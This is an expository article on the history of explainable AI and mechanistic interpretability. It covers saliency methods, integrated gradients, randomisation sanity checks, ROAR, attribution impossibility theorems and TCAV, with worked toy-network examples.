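# What Explainable AI Research Got Right Before Large Language Models, and What Mechanistic Interpretability Relearned

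## What explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability each tried to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of trained machine-learning models to people. It became prominent from about 2016, as neural networks spread into medicine, commerce and law while nobody could tell from their internal numbers why they gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field whose name dates from 2020, try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network.

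*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which methods from both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses to emotion using the standard analysis. The AI results date from 2018 to 2025. Determining whether the later researchers inherited the warning or rediscovered it requires defining a few terms.

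### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole chain as

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

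where $x$ is the input, training sets the weights $W$ and the constants $b$, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that an internal layer computes for a given input are its activations.

Suppose a toy network rates the enthusiasm of film reviews from two counts, the words of praise ($x_1$) and the exclamation marks ($x_2$). It has one internal layer with two neurons:

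$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{score} = h_1 + h_2$$

A review with three words of praise and one exclamation mark produces the activations (4, 2) and a score of 6. The two activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, which is the network's activation space. In a real model the space has thousands of dimensions, but the definitions are the same.

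The gradient measures how fast the score changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. For this review it is (2, 0). Praise raises both neurons, so it counts twice, while an exclamation mark raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. But with five exclamation marks instead of one, $h_2$ falls to zero, the activations become (8, 0) and the score rises to 8. A gradient of zero therefore means that an input has no influence near this review, though it may have some further away.

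A direction in activation space is a fixed list of numbers, one for each activation. To read a direction, one multiplies each activation by its number and adds the results. This is called projection. The direction (1, −1) gives 4 − 2 = 2, which is twice the number of exclamation marks, and the same rule holds for every review with at least as many words of praise as exclamation marks. On those reviews, the direction (1, 1) gives twice the number of words of praise. Neither neuron alone gives either count, since $h_1 = 4$ could come from three words of praise and one exclamation mark or from two of each. Real neurons can be mixed in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for both cats and cars. Such cases are a large part of why researchers moved from neurons to directions.

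Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs transform each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Because the results are added together, a researcher can try to work out what a single head or block contributed.

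### Which inputs, what information, which parts

There are at least three different things one might want to know about the toy network, and each has its own answer.

One question is which inputs mattered. XAI researchers call this feature attribution, which means scoring each input by its importance to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. Here the gradient highlights praise but not exclamation marks. Wang and colleagues point out that attribution in general has no unique solution, because a method must divide a single prediction into as many scores as there are inputs. Designers therefore add rules that a good attribution should obey, and the choice of rules is partly a matter of taste.

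Another question is what the network represents. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to see whether they contain a particular piece of information. A probe on the toy network would recover both counts perfectly. The direction (1, −1) encodes the number of exclamation marks, even though the score doesn't use it for the reviews in question.

The last question is which internal parts cause the output, and answering it requires intervening on the activations. Adding (1, 1) to the activations takes them from (4, 2) to (5, 3) and raises the score from 6 to 8. Adding (1, −1) instead takes them to (5, 1) and leaves the score at 6. So the exclamation-mark direction can be read from the activations but does not affect the score. *Dead Salmons* describes the potential error here as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, as when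 a researcher reports that a concept is decodable and treats this as evidence that the network computes with it.

Intervening on a network can also mislead. Exclamation marks do not drive the score in this example, but a careless experimenter might conclude that they do, because setting $h_1$ to zero drops the score from 6 to 2 and $h_1$ rises with every exclamation mark. The experiment also puts the network into a state, (0, 2), that no review could produce.

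Observing only the network's inputs and outputs would not show what it represents or which parts compute its scores. A different network, with a single neuron that doubled the praise count, would match its scores on every review with enough praise but hold no information about exclamation marks.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these distinctions to define its subject. An analysis is mechanistic, in its terms, if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. Ordinary attribution doesn't meet the first requirement. An ordinary probe meets the first but not the second, though it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. The paper similarly defines a "feature" as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally matters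 to it, which excludes the exclamation-mark direction.

In most XAI papers, "feature" means an input, such as a pixel or a column in a table. In mechanistic work it usually means something inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) finds that mechanistic researchers use the word both for the internal component and for the thing in the world that the component stands for. Two papers on "feature importance" may therefore study unrelated things, and papers may also describe the same experiment in entirely different terms.

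### Who worked on what

This history involves three groups of researchers. Explainable AI (XAI) researchers worked mostly on images and tables, but also on a good deal of text. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, found that 64% of XAI papers set out to explain a single prediction and that scores of input importance were the most common kind of explanation. NLP interpretability researchers, the academic community around the ACL (the main association for computational linguistics) and its BlackboxNLP workshop, cared less about justifying one decision to a user. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of their work as an attempt to find out how networks capture linguistic concepts that engineers had once built into language systems by hand. Mechanistic interpretability began with image models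 and moved to language models in 2021. Many of its researchers have come from outside both older fields, often out of concern about the risks of advanced AI.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes explainability, which deals with why a system gave an output, from interpretability, which deals with how the system works inside. Williams and colleagues instead classify explanations by audience. Some are for non-specialists, and others, including those from mechanistic work, are for theorists who want to test hypotheses about the model. Classifying by audience seems more useful because it accounts for a difference in standards. A patient or a loan applicant needs a short explanation, while a theorist can use a diagram that takes a week to read.

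Neither line is sharp. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka place mechanistic interpretability inside XAI, while Williams and colleagues extend the word "mechanistic" to older XAI work with similar goals. The techniques don't separate the fields clearly either. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that score inputs, training examples and internal components, and find the same three approaches throughout: disturb something and watch the output, take a gradient, or fit a simple linear model to the complicated one. An XAI researcher who covers part of a photograph with a grey square and a mechanistic researcher who disturbs an attention head are applying the same logic to score different things.

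The two fields also overlap in time. "Before large language models" is a loose label for the older work, convenient mainly because most people first encountered such models through ChatGPT in late 2022. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) had already traced gender bias in large pre-trained language models, including GPT-2, by treating individual neurons and attention heads as causal intermediaries between input and output. Its method and subject could both place it in mechanistic interpretability, but it came out of the NLP community.

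### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation of any kind can look right and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard definitions of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

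The toy network shows how easily this happens. A review with one word of praise and three exclamation marks scores 4. Deleting the word of praise lowers the score by 1, and deleting the exclamation marks lowers it by 2. Yet a heatmap that highlighted only the word of praise would satisfy most readers.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not prove the explanations faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and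 would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

Only indirect tests remain, and each relies on an assumption. One common assumption is that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The single-neuron network above shows why this assumption is weak, because it matches the larger network on a whole class of reviews but has a different internal structure. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. A third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which justifies the deletion test just used on the review. Exclamation marks in the toy network break this assumption because their effect depends on how much praise surrounds them.

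Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that other researchers mostly used such tests to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a counterexample always exists. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular tasks or regions of input. For example, "the score is twice the praise count" is exact when the praise count is at least the number of exclamation marks and wrong otherwise, but it is useful to anyone who knows when it applies.

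Six years later, measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) restates the distinction, citing Jacovi and Goldberg, and reports that researchers still have only proxies for faithfulness, whose results vary across tasks and models. Meanwhile, mechanistic interpretability researchers have come to use the word in a narrower sense, calling a small part of the network a faithful circuit if it reproduces the full model's performance on some task. This is closer to what XAI researchers used to call fidelity, the degree to which a simple stand-in copies a model's decisions.

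### How a lesson travels between fields

An idea can reach a newer field in three ways, and the paper trail usually separates them.

A later paper may reuse an idea and cite the earlier paper it came from. *Dead Salmons*, for example, proposes comparing every finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomised network, and cites the probing papers that anticipated this test.

A method may be passed on under another name without credit to its source. The standard example is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a paper from that year, although *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020.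 This need not involve bad faith. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a related process, "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so widely known that people stop citing its source.

Later researchers may have rediscovered an earlier idea independently. The minimum evidence for this is that the later paper doesn't cite the earlier work and shares no authors with it. Even then, independence is uncertain, because the researchers could have learned of the idea from a conversation, a lecture or a half-remembered blog post. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect public complaints from NLP researchers that newcomers were "reinventing" or "rediscovering" their tools. These complaints are good evidence that the NLP researchers were irritated and, in some cases, that citations were missing, but they don't establish whether the newcomers knew of the earlier work.

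Similarities between methods in explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability are weak evidence that either field learned from the other. Taking the gradient of a differentiable function is an obvious step that researchers in both fields would reach on their own. Both fields also drew on the same older work, so two similar methods may share a source. Many attribution methods adapt the Shapley value, which comes from game theory in 1953, and causal mediation analysis comes from the statistics of cause and effect.

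Explainable AI researchers knew that explanations should be tested on people, but they rarely ran the tests. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed giving people the input and the explanation and seeing whether they could predict the model's decision. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found 128 that had run a human study of any kind, or 0.7%. Their keyword search will have missed some studies, and not every paper needed one, but the share would still be low unless the search missed a great many.

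## Saliency maps and the tests they failed, 2016–2021

Some XAI researchers did test saliency maps, by checking them against the networks they were meant to explain. In 2017 and 2018, three overlapping teams centred on Google Brain and one team at Stanford found different ways in which popular maps could mislead. Been Kim co-wrote all three Google papers, as well as the 2017 proposal for testing explanations on people.

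### How to turn a gradient into a heatmap

The basic saliency map is older than any of these critiques. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

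$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \quad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and the weights $w$ are the gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The maps did contain some information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels. Their entry in a 2013 contest had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked locations.

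However, the gradient for an input can be zero even when that input affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

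One popular variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. In the toy review network, a review with one word of praise and three exclamation marks has a gradient of (1, 1), so gradient times input gives (1, 3), which sums to the score of 4. The method still fails on the flat function, where it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does solve that problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

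$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

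Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms because every empirical test they could think of could not separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the data. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same outputs for all inputs to receive the same attributions, so the method can never reveal how a network computes its answer. The axioms also leave some choices open. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method based on Shapley values splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that each of the newer uniqueness proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in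 advance.

Jost Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) and recommended it for its "cleaner visualizations". It changes the backward pass so that every ReLU discards negative gradients. The result is usually not the gradient of the score, and Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot show evidence against a class.

Grad-CAM works deeper in the network, at the last convolutional layer. Each channel $A^k$ of that layer is a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

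$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid cells. The map is blurry, so people often multiply it by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, which gives guided Grad-CAM. Another add-on, SmoothGrad, averages any of these maps over noisy copies of the image.

Gradients are cheap enough that mechanistic researchers later applied them to internal activations as a fast approximation to activation patching.

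### Shifting and nudging the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues built two networks for reading handwritten digits that differed only in how they coded their input. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. The second took the same values minus 1, with constants in its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues argued that they should have the same saliency maps.

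Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, but gradient times input failed, and the toy network shows why. Suppose the counter for exclamation marks starts at ten instead of zero, and the network subtracts ten internally. The review with one word of praise and three exclamation marks still scores 4 and still has a gradient of (1, 1), but gradient times input now assigns 13 to the exclamation marks instead of 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns them about −7, because zero on the new counter means minus ten exclamation marks, which no review could have.

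In the digit experiment, the integrated gradients maps stayed the same with a black image as the baseline but changed with a zero baseline. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, which changed the maps even with the black baseline. They also designed a shift to make the gradient-times-input map for one digit look like a hand-drawn cat.

This objection to integrated gradients is weaker than it looks, because shifting the baseline along with the data restores the original map. The experiment does show that the map explains a prediction relative to a chosen baseline, so a user who accepts a default may not know what comparison is being made. A black image is at least easy to understand as a baseline. Kindermans and colleagues noted that bad baselines would be harder to spot in audio and language models, where people cannot check the result by eye.

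Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for changes to the image that were too small to see and kept the predicted label, but moved the saliency map as far as possible. In one case, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the change, but the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Random changes also disrupted the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs, and found integrated gradients the hardest to attack.

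Ghorbani and colleagues explicitly said that the maps were not wrong. Suppose the counts in the toy network could be fractions. A review at (2.01, 2) scores 4.02 and has a gradient of (2, 0), so only praise matters. A review at (2, 2.01) scores 4.01 and has a gradient of (1, 1), so both inputs matter equally. Both maps are correct, because the network changes its behaviour where the two counts are equal. Large networks have a great many such boundaries. A doctor who used the map to decide where to take a biopsy would still have a problem, because they would be treating a local measurement as a general reason.

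### Deleting pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed a serious confound in the obvious test of a saliency map, which is to delete the pixels the map marks as important and measure how much worse the network does. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first network had failed because it had never seen such images.

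Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels in every training and test image with a saliency method, deletes the top fraction and trains a fresh network on what is left. If the method has found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly. They repeated the training five times for each of 18 methods at each level of deletion, on three image collections, and included two controls that ignore the network altogether: random choice and a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels deleted, where lower accuracy means a better ranking:

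| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% |

All three standard methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them improved the results greatly. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

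The benchmark may be part of the answer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so deleting scattered pixels removes little of it. Hooker and colleagues observed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this reading. On a smaller image collection, Grad-CAM did well under ROAR, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation caused no drop in accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Blurring the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to match Grad-CAM's, so ROAR scores partly reflect how smooth a map is.

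The retrained network is also not the one that the map describes, and it may rely on different evidence. It can learn from the shape of the removed regions, as Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret warned in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). Later researchers objected to the constant fill-in colour as well. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes one alternative, Eval-X, which measures the loss of accuracy with a single model trained on randomly masked images. ROAR is therefore a poor way to rank methods. Its random control is still valuable, because the standard methods had appeared to work when they were tested without retraining.

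### Networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps against a much weaker requirement than accuracy. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They removed it in two ways.

In the first test, they replaced trained weights with random ones. The cascading version started at the output and randomised one more layer at each step towards the input, until no trained weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. A second version randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depended on. The two versions gave similar results.

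In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two collections of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing, and trained networks on them until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks could only memorise the random labels, so they did no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared each map with the one from a network trained on the true labels.

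They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance, one using the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The other two, from image processing, were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four results were within 0.002 of zero.

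Adebayo and colleagues judged that gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Gradient maps changed substantially in both, but Grad-CAM's maps, measured by SSIM, stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however many layers were random. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their hands, guided backpropagation produced a map that traced the bones in convincing detail, but the map from a network with entirely random weights was virtually indistinguishable.

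Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. A bird in one photograph remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the absolute-value correlation with the original maps stayed high. The signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a person looking at the maps would not have noticed the change.

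A strip of eight pixels is enough to reproduce this. Let the first four be black (0) and the last four white (1), and let the network be a plain weighted sum, so that the gradient is just the list of weights. Multiplying by the input gives zero at every black pixel, whatever the weights are. Suppose that the trained weights on the white pixels are 2, −1, 1, −2 and that the random replacements are 1, 2, −2, −1:

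| | Black pixels | White pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, 1, −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −2, −1 |

The signed rank correlation between the two rows is exactly 0. With absolute values it is 0.78, because both maps take their shape from the picture, blank on the left and bright on the right. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives identical numbers, because it equals gradient times input for a linear network. The plain gradient doesn't keep the picture's shape, because random weights put random values on the black pixels too, and the strip is lost in the noise.

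In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed the diagnosis by dropping the factor $(x - x')$ from integrated gradients. On Inception, the maps then looked random by the third layer of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high. But the factor also makes the attributions add up to the change in the output, so removing the ghost image this way means giving up completeness.

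They got a different result for text. In BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, integrated gradients changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, with or without the factor. Researchers working with text usually sum the attributions over the list of numbers that represents each word. Positive and negative values largely cancel, and the list has no visible outline to preserve. The verdict on integrated gradients for photographs therefore does not carry over to language models.

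For images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, and found them strikingly similar. They also explained why even an untrained network can act like an edge detector. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs stays the same across a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. People tend to find outlines of objects persuasive because the outlined object is usually the one the network predicted.

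### A dispute about the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce these failures by itself. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network's output should depend on the digit, but so will the output of a random network that responds to any bright strokes. The two saliency maps would then agree even if the saliency method were perfect. Something similar could happen with ImageNet, where photographs often have a single object in the middle.

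They explained this in causal terms. The task determines both what the model learns and which images the experimenter uses, so it confounds any comparison between trained and random models. To address this, they ran the test on several tasks, including artificial ones where the right map would differ from that of a network that had learned nothing about the labels.

In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, some images contained a digit together with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit and a second learned to identify the added shape. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the examples they showed,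 and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. It passed their modified test, as did the plain gradient.

Their evidence also has a weakness, because they compared example maps by eye, although they knew where the right answer was in each image. They ran only the random-weight half of the original experiment, and tested only two methods.

The two papers can be reconciled. Yona and Greenfeld showed that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some degree, so "independent of the model" was too strong. But most users have ordinary images with one main object, like the hand X-rays, and on those a guided backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubted that the test was demanding enough to choose between methods. Comparison with ROAR supports that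 doubt, since the plain gradient passed the randomisation tests and still ranked pixels worse than chance.

### What completeness cannot deliver

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Been Kim and colleagues (2022) used a proof, rather than more tests, to show where attribution methods fail. They considered a user who wants to know how a model would respond if one input changed a little, such as whether a higher credit score would help an applicant or whether the model reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

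Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives a score of 0 at the baseline and 5 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 5, the difference between the two scores. But the score could be rising, flat or falling at the applicant's income. The attribution is the same in each case, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether earning more would raise the score.

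Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with many inputs, provided that the class of models is rich enough to bend freely away from the example and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. It follows that every rule for reading off the answer from the attribution satisfies

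$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none, each for the least favourable model. Coin-flipping achieves equality. The plain gradient escapes the theorem, and for small enough changes it answers such questions perfectly.

A worst-case theorem does not establish whether the worst case ever occurs in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could be used to judge whether to raise or lower an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

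People had been relying on these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. This can take a lot of computation. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would guarantee no false alarms and catch over 90% of real effects.

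By 2022, readers of this literature could take two simple precautions. The first was not to judge an explanation by its looks, since the methods that produced the cleanest images were often the least sensitive to the network. The second was to run the same analysis on an untrained network, ideally on a task where the correct explanation would look different from the input. This control can only rule explanations out, but it doesn't require a theory of what makes an explanation good, and it applies to any method that takes a network as input. Researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoders.

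## Concept vectors and probing classifiers, 2016–2022

A saliency map may highlight a zebra's flank, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline. While co-writing critiques of saliency maps, Been Kim was also developing a way to test directly whether the stripes mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept that the user defines with example images.

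Meanwhile, NLP researchers were training probes, which are almost the same kind of classifier, on language model activations. Between 2018 and 2021 they worked out, in more detail than image researchers did, how little a successful classifier proves.

### How TCAV works

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped examples from the random ones with a flat boundary in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

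So far the user knows only that the two sets of photographs produce different activations. To find out whether the difference matters for zebras, TCAV takes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations for photograph $x$, $h$ is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1.

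Suppose the layer has two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations by 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.004. For another zebra photograph, with a gradient of (1, −1), the sensitivity would be −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so if 80 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a photograph with a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes as much as one with 0.4.

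A linear classifier will produce a vector from any two sets of images, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues built a significance test into the method. They trained the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random photographs, and ran a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. The null hypothesis was an average score of 0.5, which they took to mean no relation between the concept and the class. They also halved the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing more than one hypothesis. In one layer, TCAV gave a high score for dots in zebras, but the test showed that the score was not statistically significant.

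For their control, Kim and colleagues kept the trained network and varied the photographs on one side of the classifier, whereas Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network to test saliency maps. All of Kim and colleagues' runs share the same concept examples, so the test can't detect badly chosen ones. A small effect can also pass the test easily. If the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs would be highly significant.

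Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two standard image classifiers, using concepts that were not among the networks' class labels. As expected, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". With only 30 photographs from a search engine, they showed that arms mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier computer-generated images of dumbbells, which had arms attached.

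They also examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It often graded mild cases one level too high, and TCAV found that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm typical of the next level up. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. A heatmap could have shown where an aneurysm was in one patient's eye, but not how aneurysms affected the network's score across all images of a given grade.

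### Captions with a known answer

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed on it. The caption always named the object in one version of the dataset, while in others a random word replaced the correct caption with a fixed probability. They trained four networks on versions with different amounts of caption noise, so that each might learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

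They then tested each network on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. All four networks relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs, but for cucumbers, which one a network relied on more depended on the noise in its training captions. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern in both classes.

Kim and colleagues showed 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saliency maps for two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw four images at a time with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not.

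The study is good evidence against using these two kinds of map for this purpose, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because nobody in it was asked to interpret TCAV scores. TCAV also had an advantage, since the researchers already knew that the picture and the caption were the two concepts worth testing. TCAV would not show a user that the network relies on captions unless the user thought to test for them.

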